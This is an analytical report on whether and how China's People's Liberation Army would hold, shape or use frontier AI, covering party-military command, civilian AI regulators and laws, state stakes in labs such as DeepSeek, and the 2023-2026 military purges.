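# The People's Liberation Army's Role in Any Chinese AI-Enabled Bid for Dominance

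## The party's army and the degrees of control over advanced AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party. It was founded in 1927, won the civil war for the party in 1949, and last fought a war in the 1970s. Its official budget for 2026 is about $281 billion, second only to that of the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). Experts estimate that China actually spends well above the official figure. Since the mid-2000s, Chinese leaders have wanted information technology in every part of the force. More recently, they have called for "intelligentized" warfare, the PLA's term for war in which AI drives sensing, decision-making and action.

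China might one day go beyond using AI for better weapons and try to turn frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) into lasting dominance over other states. The PLA could own the technology, steer what its developers build, or merely buy some of it. How much control, if any, would the army have, and would its control make China's use of AI more aggressive or more constrained than civilian control would?

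### An army that answers to the party

Unlike soldiers in liberal democracies, who owe loyalty to a constitution, PLA officers owe it to the Communist Party. Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), the armed forces belong to the people and the party leads them. Most officers are party members. Li (2022), in *The People's Liberation Army as a Party Army*, counted 39 officers among the 204 full members of the Central Committee elected in 2017. No officer has sat on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that leads the party, since an admiral retired from it in 1997. Li thinks this exclusion keeps generals out of civilian policy and gives the leader's colleagues few chances to make allies among them.

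The party commands the PLA through the Central Military Commission (CMC), which also directs the militia and the People's Armed Police (PAP), a paramilitary internal security force that includes the coast guard. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary and a civilian, chairs the CMC. Its only other member is General Zhang Shengmin, a vice chairman who also holds a post in military discipline. Purges have removed the other five of the seven members who sat on it in 2022. The Central Committee raised Zhang to the Politburo on October 29, 2026, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). The meeting's communiqué named nobody to replace the purged members, according to ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026). The next party congress, which will renew the leading bodies, is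 due in the second half of 2027.

### What the chairman decides

The CMC's chairman has final authority over all military matters, a rule Chinese officials call the chairman responsibility system. It has been in the state constitution since 1982, but the party added it to its own charter only in 2017. Under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, the vice chairmen ran much of the army themselves.

Xi has used his time in office to spell out what the rule requires. Most of the regulations are secret, so Snape, in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*, pieced them together from the few public texts and from Chinese articles about the others. By her account, the chairman must approve troop operations, the appointment and removal of senior officers, spending on major projects, and the development or import of major weapons. He signs every document issued in the CMC's name. A vice chairman needs his approval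 even to leave Beijing on a troop inspection. A 2014 regulation added procedures to keep him informed. Lower party organizations ask for instructions and report back on what they did, inspectors check that they complied, and staff screen the information sent upward.

A military AI project that counts as major weapons development needs the consent of Xi, a civilian politician. PLA control of such a project might therefore mean only that Xi controls it through officers instead of ministries. The army could pursue its own aims only if officers had room to act without him.

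They probably have some. Wuthnow (2025), in *A New Step in China's Military Reform*, points out that Xi chairs the CMC part-time, alongside his work on politics, diplomacy and the economy, and is unlikely to have the time or expertise to guide information warfare. Wuthnow also found no one else on the CMC with a high-technology background. Snape does not claim that the system works as designed, and she notes that too many requests for instructions can overload the channel. The concentration of authority on paper is therefore well documented, but its extent in practice is much less so.

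### Two heads for every unit

From the regiment upward, each major unit has a commander and a political commissar, who share authority. The commissar is responsible for the unit's loyalty to the party. The two hold the same grade, and the commissar co-signs orders. A party standing committee, usually with the commissar as secretary and the commander as deputy, discusses and votes on all important matters. The commander then carries out the military decisions and the commissar carries out the political ones. Political officers also approve promotions and watch the commander for departures from party policy, according to a US Army guide, T2COM's *PLAA Political Officers* (2025).

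In a war or crisis, the commander may act on his own judgment without first consulting the party committee, and explain himself to it afterward. If a decision-support system (software that sorts information and proposes options) recommends a strike that must begin within minutes, one officer may therefore weigh that advice alone.

Commissars come from within the PLA, depend on it for promotion and report to no civilian party office, so Li considers it seriously flawed to see them as the civilian party's agents inside the army. A commissar who wants promotion does better to report his unit's successes and help the commander hide its failures than to expose those failures. Li draws here on the economist Anthony Downs, who argued that inspectors grow half-hearted unless their career path is separate from that of the people they inspect. Li adds that investigators have caught as many political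 officers in corruption as other officers. Xi has since moved the discipline inspectors, prosecutors and courts out of the political-work system and into reporting lines that lead directly to the chairman. If Li is right, commissars are unlikely to act as a civilian check on how their units use AI.

### Services, arms and the reform of April 2024

The PLA has four services: the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Rocket Force, which holds China's land-based nuclear and conventional missiles. Their headquarters handle planning, training and equipment but are outside the operational chain of command, as the Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* explains. Five regional theater commands direct combat operations.

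Besides its services, the PLA has four "arms" that supply specialized support. A defense ministry spokesman listed them in April 2024, as the state broadcaster CGTN (2024) reported. The Joint Logistic Support Force dates from 2016. The other three, the Aerospace Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Information Support Force, took over the work of the Strategic Support Force, which Xi had created in 2015 and dissolved in April 2024. The Aerospace Force handles satellites and the means of attacking enemy satellites. The Cyberspace Force conducts offensive cyber operations and electronic warfare. The Information Support Force runs and defends the PLA's own networks, and the analysts John Costello and Joe McReynolds assess that it also provides navigation, mapping and weather data. Each arm now reports directly to the CMC.

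None of them is openly the army's AI command. The Strategic Support Force had also been responsible for testing new technology, and The Strategist's *New Chinese reform addresses overlaps, reflects challenge of military control* could not establish who took over that task.

### Holding, shaping and using AI

Military control over AI comes in degrees, and three words will keep them apart.

To hold AI, the army would have to direct its developers. A CMC department might, for example, appoint the head of a frontier laboratory, command the data center where the model trains, and decide who may run the finished product. Chinese law does not give the army that much control even over ordinary weapons. The State Council, China's cabinet, leads defense research and production, and the CMC collaborates with it. However, *China's military takes charge of war powers with new defence law* (Chan) reported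 that revisions in force since January 2021 weakened the State Council's role and let the CMC mobilize civilian resources in defense of the national interest. The army might therefore be able to take over a laboratory in an emergency, even if it held none in peacetime.

Shaping AI means setting the aims of its development while others carry it out. The CMC determines which weapons and equipment the forces are to have, and a civilian institute that trains a model to meet such a requirement serves the army's purpose while managing its own work. In a small recent case, a CMC department and the party's Publicity Department jointly issued a national defense education plan for 2026 to 2030. The plan supports a foundational large model for the defense sector, according to UA.News' *China unveils AI-based defence education plan through 2030*, which relayed a report in the *South China Morning Post*.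 This is weak evidence of any influence over the leading AI companies, because the plan's full text is not public and its subject is teaching.

Using AI makes the PLA a customer. For example, a theater headquarters might run its decision-support system on a model that a company trained and continues to update. Wuthnow thinks it logical to assume that the Information Support Force will introduce such tools. He cites a PLA senior colonel who wrote that commanders in earlier wars spent 85 percent of their time processing information and only 15 percent on operational questions. The colonel promised that networked command systems would reverse the proportions, but he was advocating a reform, and his figures reflect his hopes for it rather than test results.

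The boundaries blur in practice. A big enough customer shapes what suppliers build. Military-civil fusion, the policy of making civilian technology, firms and universities serve the military and vice versa, is partly meant to blur the boundaries. A useful test is who could refuse whom. If the party or the company can withdraw the model and leave the army without it, the army is a user, however many copies it runs.

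### What a bid for dominance would be

Dominance here means that China could impose terms on other states, including the United States, that they could not later undo. Taking Taiwan would not be enough, nor would having the world's strongest armed forces if rivals could still resist or catch up.

The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes the PLA as a key component of China's ambition to displace the United States as the most powerful nation. The goals it lists for 2027 are decisive victory over Taiwan, a "strategic counterbalance" against the United States, and deterrence and control of other countries in the region. Those are the aims of a regional power that wants to hold off a stronger one, as interpreted by a rival's defense ministry. China's official goals are a "world-class" military and national rejuvenation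 by 2049, and the National People's Congress wrote opposition to "aggression and expansion" into the defense law. That wording is little reassurance, because a government planning dominance would be unlikely to say so in a statute. No public document shows that Beijing has decided on an AI-enabled bid, and both questions are about what the army would do if it did.

### Starting a war and attacking within one

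"Aggressive" can mean ready to start a war, or it can mean preferring to attack once a war has begun or looks certain. A government may be very slow to fight and still have an army that plans to strike first and hard.

Under Chinese law, the legislature decides on war and peace, while the CMC decides on military strategy and operational guidelines. Xi heads the party, the state and the army, so this division hardly binds him. It better describes the role of the officers beneath him, who can only advise on whether to go to war but write the plans for how to fight it.

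Those plans leave ample room for attack. The Congressional Research Service explains that "active defense", the defining concept of Chinese strategy since 1949, allows offensive operations in pursuit of goals that Beijing calls defensive. PLA theorists also write about "system destruction warfare", the idea that a side wins by keeping its own networks working while wrecking the enemy's. An officer who believes this has a reason to attack satellites and command links early, whatever he thought of the decision to fight.

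AI could affect either disposition. Software that finds targets faster makes attack more attractive to people already at war. Confidence matters earlier, when leaders are deciding whether to go to war. Wuthnow argues that the 2024 reform could raise Chinese leaders' faith in the PLA and so change how they see the costs and risks of aggression, and better AI might do the same. The two dispositions can also reinforce each other, since leaders who think the first strike decides a war have less reason to wait for the other side to attack.

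Judging whether China would start a war requires different evidence from judging how it would fight one. Records of which states started past wars, and under what kind of leader, help with the first question. Military doctrine and weapons purchases are mostly evidence about the second. An order for strike drones, for example, reveals little about whether or when Beijing wants to use them.

### Why each kind of evidence is partial

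The short life of the Strategic Support Force illustrates the difficulty. Xi hailed it as a new type of combat force at its founding, then abolished it eight years later. PLA sources gave no explanation. Costello and McReynolds suggested that it was a temporary incubator for space and cyber units, or that corruption hastened its end. Wuthnow doubts both explanations because the PLA had never set up a temporary major headquarters and the Rocket Force survived its scandals. He thinks the Strategic Support Force had become an unnecessary layer of management. All three analysts rely on much the same public facts, and none can verify Xi's motive.

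Every source on the PLA's relation to AI has a version of this gap. Laws and organization charts establish who holds formal authority, but the CMC's working rules are secret. Officers' careers show who rises and falls, but the official reasons are given in stock phrases. In January 2026, the army's newspaper accused two generals of "seriously trampling on" the chairman responsibility system and, in Snape's reading, left open what they had done. Past leadership struggles show how soldiers behaved when the party split, though Li cautions that Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping had personal followings in the army that later leaders lack.

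Military writings show what officers want from AI, which may differ from what their superiors have adopted. Procurement notices are better evidence of what the army is doing, but they cover only what it is willing to buy openly. Diplomats' statements are meant for foreign audiences and need to be checked against what the PLA builds.

The remaining evidence comes largely from outside China. Theories of military organizations and statistics on war draw on many countries, and the PLA adds few recent cases because it has not fought a war since the 1970s. Experiments can isolate how AI advice affects a decision, which documents cannot do. But outside researchers cannot run them on serving PLA commanders with the PLA's own systems, so they use other people and other models.

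## Who formally controls Chinese frontier AI, by law and organization chart

Formally, civilians control frontier AI in China. Party commissions set its direction, and a regulator and several ministries write and enforce the rules. The army has its own technology departments, but their formal authority covers military equipment and networks. Below Xi Jinping, the civilian and military chains of authority have few formal links. The main one is a party commission on military-civil fusion, which Xi also heads.

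### The civilian bodies

Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, mapped the civilian bureaucracy after the May 2026 summit between Xi and Donald Trump. He calls parts of the map informed speculation, because rivalries between agencies are hard to see from outside. These are its main bodies:

| Body | Senior figure | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Central Science and Technology Commission (party) | Ding Xuexiang, chair | Directs science and technology policy |
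| Ministry of Science and Technology | Yin Hejun, minister | Serves as the commission's office; funds major national projects |
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (party) | Cai Qi, chair | Directs policy on the internet and data |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Answers to Cai's commission | Writes and enforces binding AI rules; registers and tests models |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Zheng Shanjie, chairman | Coordinates AI policy across ministries; plans computing infrastructure |
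| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier who oversees it | Handles industrial uses, technical standards and some testing |

The party revived the Science and Technology Commission in 2023, moving science policy from a State Council ministry to a party body. Ding is the only trained engineer on the Politburo Standing Committee and spent nearly two decades in materials science and research administration, according to IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict and cooperation. He is also executive vice premier. According to the Asia Society, whoever holds that post runs the fusion commission's general office, so a civilian manages the main formal link between technology policy and the army's needs.

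The Cyberspace Administration has the most direct power over AI companies. It built its system of registration and pre-release testing to keep AI-generated text and images from undermining censorship. In the past two years it has also begun to address AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents. In 2025, two bodies under it published a risk framework that covers loss of human control. Cai, Xi's chief of staff, now chairs the commission that oversees the administration, a post Xi used to hold.

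The NDRC's strengths are funding and coordination. After ChatGPT appeared, China's top leaders told it to coordinate AI policy but never announced the decision, Sheehan writes. In March 2025 its chairman presented a state venture capital fund meant to draw $138 billion over 20 years from local governments and private firms, the journalist Scott Nover reported. The industry ministry has a more technical role. It co-signs the regulator's AI rules, and its institutes set standards and evaluate models.

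### The army's technology departments

Three bodies under the CMC have an obvious interest in AI. The Joint Staff Department plans operations and supports command, so it would be a natural user of decision-support systems. Its chief, General Liu Zhenli, was one of the two generals the army's newspaper accused in January 2026. Whoever runs the department now has no seat on the CMC.

The Equipment Development Department oversees weapons development and purchasing, and it houses China's crewed space agency. The Science and Technology Commission advises on long-range defense research and sponsors some of it. Both date from Xi's 2015 reforms. Neither has a published mandate to license, test or direct commercial AI models.

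Export controls on AI that Beijing proposed in October 2026 put two civilian ministries in charge of who may export China's best models. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the commerce and science ministries issued the AI proposal by themselves. The military's Equipment Development Department joined the commerce ministry and the customs service only for the package's controls on drones. The army did not sign the AI proposal, even though it covers high-performance agents used in defense systems. Army officers may well have commented in private.

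### Who sets the priorities

The State Council has issued China's main AI development plans. The latest is AI Plus, a 2025 initiative to spread AI through the economy and public services. The NDRC leads its implementation. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* contrasts this broad deployment with an AI program confined to a state weapons complex. The agency that supervises the largest state-owned companies is also pressing them to invest in computing and support AI Plus. Officials whom Beijing judges on the results would have reason to resist if the army wanted to take over the same chips and engineers.

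The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, gives the army a larger place. Nishanth P reports in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* that the plan's military priorities include AI, unmanned systems and networked information infrastructure. The Central Committee approved recommendations for the plan in October 2025. The State Council then submitted a draft to the legislature, which adopted it in March 2026.

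The same plan provides for government purchases of computing services, leasing of computing power, national monitoring and allocation of that power, and evaluation of models, according to The Cairo Review. These are tools for civilian ministries. The army's goals therefore appear inside a civilian plan whose direction the party sets. This is good evidence that Beijing wants AI in its forces, but much weaker evidence that the army shapes what the frontier labs build, because the military passages concern the PLA's own modernization. It is also unclear from the adoption procedure who wrote those passages.

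### Where the law draws the line

The clearest legal boundary is in the Cybersecurity Law, whose amended version took effect in January 2026. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, translated the full text as *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Article 9 makes the cyberspace regulator responsible for coordinating cybersecurity, alongside the telecommunications authorities and the police. Article 20, the main addition on AI, commits the state to support research, training data and computing power and to strengthen risk monitoring, but assigns none of this to the army.

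Under Article 79, the CMC separately regulates the security of military networks. This keeps the civilian regulator out of the army's systems but gives the army no authority over other networks. The law does not define a military network, so both the CMC and the civilian regulator could claim jurisdiction over a company's data center if it ran a model for a theater command.

Article 54 of the Data Security Law of 2021 makes the same division for data, leaving the protection of military data to rules written by the CMC. The interim measures on generative AI, which seven civilian agencies issued in 2023, have no such clause and hardly need one, because they apply only to services offered to the public in China. They don't cover a model that the army runs for its own staff or one that a private lab has trained but not released.

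### A breakthrough at a private lab

Suppose that, in peacetime, a private Chinese company announces a model that finds software vulnerabilities far better than anything its rivals have. The company has not yet released the model, and its engineers want to publish the weights, the numbers that determine how the model works.

**Inspection.** The Cybersecurity Law applies to "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or manages a computer network, including the lab. Article 51 requires the lab to cooperate with lawful inspections by the cyberspace regulator and other civilian agencies. If officials at provincial level or above find a significant security risk, Article 58 lets them summon the head of the company, and the company must then fix the problem. Article 30 requires the lab to give the police and state security agencies technical help in protecting national security and investigating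 crimes.

The army has narrower legal access to the lab. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work, including that of military intelligence bodies. Military intelligence officers could ask the lab to test its model on foreign software, but using the law to run the company would be hard to justify.

On paper, the civilian regulator could not freely share what it learned. Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law allows officials to use information from their oversight work only to safeguard cybersecurity, and Article 74 prescribes disciplinary action for breaches. An official could argue that using the information to equip China's own hackers safeguards cybersecurity, but the restriction still means that the military does not automatically get access to what a civilian inspection finds.

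Inside China, the Cyberspace Administration can hold back the release of a public AI service through its registration and testing requirements. The fines in the Cybersecurity Law would not deter a rich company, since the largest fixed fine is 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million. In serious cases of failing to remove prohibited content, the law also allows the stronger penalties of suspending a company's business and revoking its license.

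The commerce and science ministries regulate the export of AI models. Their October proposal would require a license to export vulnerability-finding technology above a set standard, as well as the weights and source code of the most powerful models. The thresholds for those models include 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training, 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) or a global top-ten ranking in certain capabilities. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max reach the parameter threshold, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

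Under the proposal, foreign customers could still use a restricted model online, and technology already in the public domain through open-source release would be exempt. If the engineers published their weights, the new rules might no longer apply, so officials who wanted to stop them would have to act beforehand or use another power. The list was still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But since October 16, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry, including deals already under way.

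In peacetime, the state can buy or lease computing services and pressure the state-owned companies that supply them. Requisition is mainly an emergency power. The National Defense Mobilization Law, as passed in 2010, lets governments requisition civilian equipment and premises, plausibly including data centers, once the state has decided to mobilize and its reserves fall short. Military units submit the requests, but local governments do the requisitioning. The revised defense law strengthened the Central Military Commission's role in mobilization, according to Chan, so local officials might not examine such requests very closely.

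China's mobilization law allows governments to assign most working-age adults to duties that support military operations, but in peacetime neither it nor the Cybersecurity Law lets a general order a private company's researchers into a military program. The army could offer the researchers a contract or jobs. The party could press the company's founder, or arrange for a state-owned company to set up a joint laboratory with the company. If the researchers agreed to work on military networks, the Central Military Commission's security rules would apply to them there.

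In this scenario, civilian agencies can almost immediately inspect the model and delay its release. The army can seek help with intelligence work. For anything else, it has to buy what it wants or ask the party to get it. Mobilization would improve the army's legal position more than any technical breakthrough.

### How closely Beijing holds the leading labs

Beijing has increased its control over the labs in 2026, mostly by investing in them and restricting what they send abroad. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had been almost completely controlled by its founder, the hedge fund billionaire Liang Wenfeng, and that its first outside money came from the state. The company raised more than $7.4 billion in its first funding round. Most investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages and could not sell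 their stakes for five years. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invested directly, kept its voting rights and may sell at any time, according to the trade publication Capacity, which cited earlier coverage by The Information.

Liang reportedly keeps absolute control of DeepSeek, so the fund's votes cannot override him, but they give a state investor a formal voice that other shareholders lack. According to the state newspaper China Daily, state-backed funds from Beijing and Shanghai and the state-owned operator China Mobile have also bought stakes in Moonshot AI. None of the named investors belongs to the army.

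State shareholding in an AI lab is a poor sign of a coming state takeover. Zhang (2026) points out that the Trump administration was also reportedly discussing stakes in OpenAI and other American labs, although she sees stark differences between the Chinese and American governments' strategies.

In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had also held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about export limits and harsher penalties for technology theft. When the draft controls appeared in October, the commerce ministry said they were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

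Beijing can punish a technology company without owning it. After Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized financial regulators, Beijing cancelled Ant Group's $37 billion share sale and fined Alibaba $2.75 billion, according to War on the Rocks. The pressure has varied over time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes 2017 to early 2020 as a period of ambitious goals and minimal AI regulation. A crackdown followed, but after ChatGPT showed how far China trailed the United States, leaders reconsidered how much control to impose.

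### Would Beijing nationalize a breakthrough?

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing would steer its labs long before it seized them. The party can already influence them through registration, data rules, state customers and access to computing power, so it would gain less from a takeover than Washington would. It would also risk a good deal, because the labs depend on talented engineers, open research, paying customers and the freedom to try new designs. Officials could take over a company in a day, but its best people could then leave.

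The article lists five situations that could change the calculation:

- An indispensable lab resists state guidance, especially on military or security uses.
- A model contributes to a major safety or political incident.
- China faces a war or acute crisis, for example over Taiwan.
- The United States crosses a dangerous capability threshold while China still relies on private firms with different incentives.
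- Leading labs come to depend on foreign computing or capital in ways Beijing cannot accept.

Even then, it predicts that Beijing would start with tighter licensing, a deeper party presence in the company and mandatory government access, and leave formal expropriation for last.

There are some reasons to hold the opposite view, that a breakthrough would go straight to the army. China's AI rules deal mainly with products offered to the public, and leaders might never want to release a model that could cripple foreign networks. The CMC already has its own secure networks, which the civilian regulator does not supervise. PLA commanders who came to depend on the model would also want a guarantee that no company could withdraw it. The Cairo Review expects military dependence to bring similar demands in Washington, for assured access and the right to override a developer.

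None of this requires the army to own the lab. Civilian leaders could order the company to install a copy of the model on military networks and keep it updated. That would give commanders what they need while keeping the researchers in an organization that can still recruit. The army would then be what this report calls a privileged user, because someone else would direct the next round of training.

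The army is also poorly placed to take over an AI laboratory after the purges and the breakup of the Strategic Support Force, which used to test new technology. A leader who has just purged his generals for disloyalty has reason to hesitate before giving the army the most powerful technology in the country. But he might trust the replacements he picked himself more than he trusts a billionaire founder.

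Civilian custody with compulsory military access is therefore the most likely outcome in peacetime. A war over Taiwan would make the case for military control much stronger, because the mobilization laws would then apply and secrecy would matter more than recruitment. Xi could also create a small party body, chaired by himself, that includes both ministers and officers. The fusion commission is a precedent for putting a technology of military value directly under the party leader. Neither the ministries nor the generals would then have custody of the model on their own.

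### Power the charts leave out

The NDRC's position suggests that all these charts may be incomplete. If Sheehan is right, the NDRC was privately given the job of coordinating AI policy across the Chinese government, and outsiders inferred this partly from the order of signatures on regulations. Sheehan has heard that one of the agency's vice-chairs leads a working group on AI but could not confirm it. If China's leaders gave a civilian agency such a role without announcing it, they could do the same for a department of the CMC.

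Beijing has also disclosed little about who sits on the Science and Technology Commission. Its chair is a civilian, but a military officer could be a member without the public knowing. Some lines on Sheehan's chart represent control that exists only on paper, and others represent control that exists only in practice.

Personal ties may matter more than the law or the organization chart. Zheng Shanjie of the NDRC is a protégé of He Lifeng, a vice premier who once ran the commission. Cai Qi's authority over AI owes much to his closeness to Xi. A senior title might give a general no influence over a laboratory's work, but a general with similar access could influence it through a conversation that leaves no legal record.

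The army's absence from official lists is also weak evidence that it has no say in Chinese AI. China sent representatives of five civilian government bodies and a party foreign affairs commission to its 2024 talks with the United States on AI, but no one from the army. As far as Sheehan recalls, the American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State and Commerce departments. He did not list the Pentagon either, though it has a say in American AI.

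## What officers' careers show about the purges of 2023 to 2026

Since July 2023, Xi Jinping has removed, or appears to have removed, most of the generals who led the PLA when his third term began. Beijing has explained almost none of these cases in detail, but analysts can use public information about officers' careers to check who served together, who bought weapons and who commanded troops. Xi's motive matters for AI because he has more reason to keep frontier AI from the PLA if he was breaking up a disloyal force than if he was repairing one that could not fight.

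### From the Rocket Force to the high command

The purge began in July 2023 with the leaders of the Rocket Force. Li Shangfu lost his post as defense minister later that year, and in June 2024 the party expelled both him and his predecessor, Wei Fenghe. *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* (Wuthnow 2026) quotes the official charge that both men had solicited "huge sums of money". Investigators also accused Li, who had once run the Equipment Development Department, of having "polluted" the equipment sector.

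In October 2025, the defense ministry announced the expulsion of nine more senior officers, including He Weidong, a CMC vice chairman, and Miao Hua, who ran the CMC's Political Work Department and so had a large say in appointments. Days later, the Central Committee approved their removal at its Fourth Plenum, according to CNA's *Military Purges at China's Fourth Plenum Have Implications for Readiness* (2025). OSW, a Polish research institute, found that 22 of the committee's 33 generals did not attend. The army had expelled eight of the absentees, and what had happened to the other fourteen was not publicly known.

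Xi then turned on Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC). Zhang was the son of a revolutionary hero, a longtime associate of Xi and one of the few serving generals who had fought in a war. On January 24, 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations into him and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. The Politburo approved the CMC's reports on both cases on September 21, and the two men were expelled from the party and the military. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) gave no reason beyond serious violations of discipline and law.

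The Fifth Plenum confirmed the expulsions on October 29. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) reports that 162 full members and 117 alternates attended. According to HK01's *五中全會｜開除33名高層黨籍 含馬興瑞張又俠 改革開放後最多*, that was about 74 percent of the people elected in 2022, the lowest share at any plenum since the reforms of 1978, and the 33 expulsions were the most any plenum had confirmed in that period.

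Fewer than half of the 33 people expelled from the party were military officers. The committee approved reports on 18 civilian officials, submitted by the party's discipline commission, and 16 officers, submitted by the CMC, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *刘建超、钟绍军等33人被开除党籍 李云泽被撤销党内职务*. One of the civilians, a financial regulator, lost only his party posts. Those expelled included several defense-industry executives. Other officers missed the meeting, which has led to speculation about further removals, according to UA.News' *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo*, which relayed a report in The Japan Times.

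### Counting officers who disappear

The fullest count comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its database, CSIS (2026), stops at February 20, 2026, and covers only generals, lieutenant generals and their naval equivalents, because too little is public about lower ranks. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) uses the database to count 36 officers whom Beijing had officially purged since 2022 and another 65 who were missing or potentially purged, for a total of 101.

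The group of 65 consists of officers who missed important meetings that they would normally attend. The count relies on absences because official confirmation is slow, with investigations often taking months and sometimes a year. If an officer sits on the Central Committee, a plenum must also review his case, although the Politburo may already have expelled him by then. In August 2025, Fang Yongxiang, who had directed the CMC's General Office, missed Xi's meeting with officers stationed in Tibet. Observers speculated about his career, and 14 months later the Fifth Plenum confirmed his expulsion.

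An officer's absence from public view is also an unreliable sign of a purge. Wang Qiang, then commander of the Central Theater, went missing and was probably under investigation, but he reappeared before Xi replaced him. Of the 35 full generals and admirals Xi promoted from 2020 onward, 32 seem to have come under investigation and 29 count as confirmed or potential purges, so three seem to have survived an inquiry. If a third of the 65 uncertain cases were false alarms, the total number of purged officers would still be about 79.

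The losses are heaviest among the most senior officers. Of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or reached that rank later, 41 are confirmed or potential purge cases. Lin and colleagues also found that, in February, 11 of 52 key leadership posts had a regular holder, 23 had an acting one, and 12 appeared vacant. They had no information on the other six.

In CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, counted posts instead of people. In the PLA, an officer's grade, which corresponds to the level of the unit he leads, matters more than his rank. Fravel identified 176 leadership posts: six seats on the CMC, 25 posts at the grade of theater commander and 145 at the grade of deputy theater commander. He estimated that purges had affected about 52 percent of them. He counted each post once, even if several holders had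 been purged, as with the four successive commanders of the Rocket Force. His figures for each grade add up to slightly less, about 49 percent.

The 52 percent figure includes the uncertain cases and counts every post that has lost a holder since 2022, though many have since been filled. It is most useful for judging how hard it will be to rebuild the senior ranks. Only deputies can be promoted to the theater grade, usually after three to five years as deputies, and 56 of them have gone.

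### Four explanations for 43 careers

Wuthnow sorts the usual explanations for the purges by whether Xi's motive was political or professional and whether he targeted one group or the whole system.

| Motive | One group | The whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Factional strife: removing a rival clique | Power consolidation: keeping all generals afraid |
| Professional | Targeted cleanup: ending graft in one network or sector | Overall readiness: making the army fit for war |

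He tests them against the careers of 43 officers whom the Department of War's 2025 report listed as purged between 2023 and December 2025. Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were purged too late to be included. In Xi's first campaign, from 2012 to 2015, the targets were mostly army officers at lower grades, and many were political commissars or held obscure regional posts. The 43 were more senior and included more officers from the Navy and the Rocket Force. Most had spent their careers in operational roles.

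The first year of the purges is consistent with a targeted cleanup. Before June 2024, 13 of the 15 officers purged had ties to the Rocket Force or the Equipment Development Department. That month, Xi called senior officers to Yan'an, the party's wartime base, and told discipline inspectors to widen their search. After the meeting, 21 of the 25 officers purged came from other parts of the PLA, so the investigation had clearly spread beyond weapons buying. Wuthnow could not date three other cases.

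In the factional account, a "Fujian clique" around He Weidong and Miao Hua, who had both served in the 31st Group Army in Fujian province, opposed an old guard led by Zhang Youxia. Wuthnow found that 18 of the 43 officers had a career link to He Weidong, meaning they had served in the same command or in the same theater at the same time. Ten had a similar link to Miao. Seven had held senior posts in the Eastern Theater, which faces Taiwan, around the time He Weidong commanded it.

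Wuthnow still thinks the faction theory is weak. Most of the 43 had no link to He Weidong or Miao Hua, and only four, including He and Miao themselves, had served in the 31st Group Army. He Ping, the political commissar who ran the Eastern Theater alongside He Weidong, was not purged. Wuthnow also cites the political scientist Daniel Mattingly, whose study of 12,000 promotions found that the patronage of CMC vice chairmen has counted for much less under Xi. The figure of 18 would be more informative if compared with the same figure for officers who kept their jobs, since a theater commander works near many senior officers. But Zhang's downfall, three months after He Weidong's expulsion, rules out the simplest version of the faction theory, in which Zhang's side had won.

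Power consolidation explains the purges better than Wuthnow allows. The analyst Guoguang Wu argues that Xi follows a "Stalin logic" of constant upheaval, in which even his own appointees are possible enemies. Wuthnow accepts that this fits Zhang Youxia. After He Weidong fell, Zhang and Liu were the only operational commanders left on the CMC, and Zhang had enough prestige to look like a threat. Wuthnow doubts that it explains the other purges, because few of those officers had long ties to Zhang and none had served in his 13th Group Army. But a ruler who fears any powerful general would purge them whether or not they had ties to Zhang.

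Wuthnow prefers the readiness explanation. Xi wants the PLA to reach its 2027 goals, and missiles that might not work would directly threaten them, so the Rocket Force scandal gave him reason to look for problems in other parts of the PLA. Of the 25 officers who fell after Yan'an, 16 were operational commanders responsible for keeping forces ready to fight. For 2025, the army told its discipline inspectors to focus on combat readiness, including unrealistic combat training. Wuthnow suggests that He and his Eastern Theater colleagues might have hidden poor exercise results. That would explain the cluster of cases around He without assuming they were a faction, but it is conjecture.

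The evidence for readiness as a motive also fits fear of a coup, because the commanders who prepare troops for war could also use them against Xi. Wuthnow argues that Xi, unlike Stalin, spared most senior officers, as a pragmatic leader preparing for war would. Xi did spare most of the hundreds of generals and admirals, but Wuthnow's argument is hard to reconcile with the confirmed or suspected loss of 41 of the top 47.

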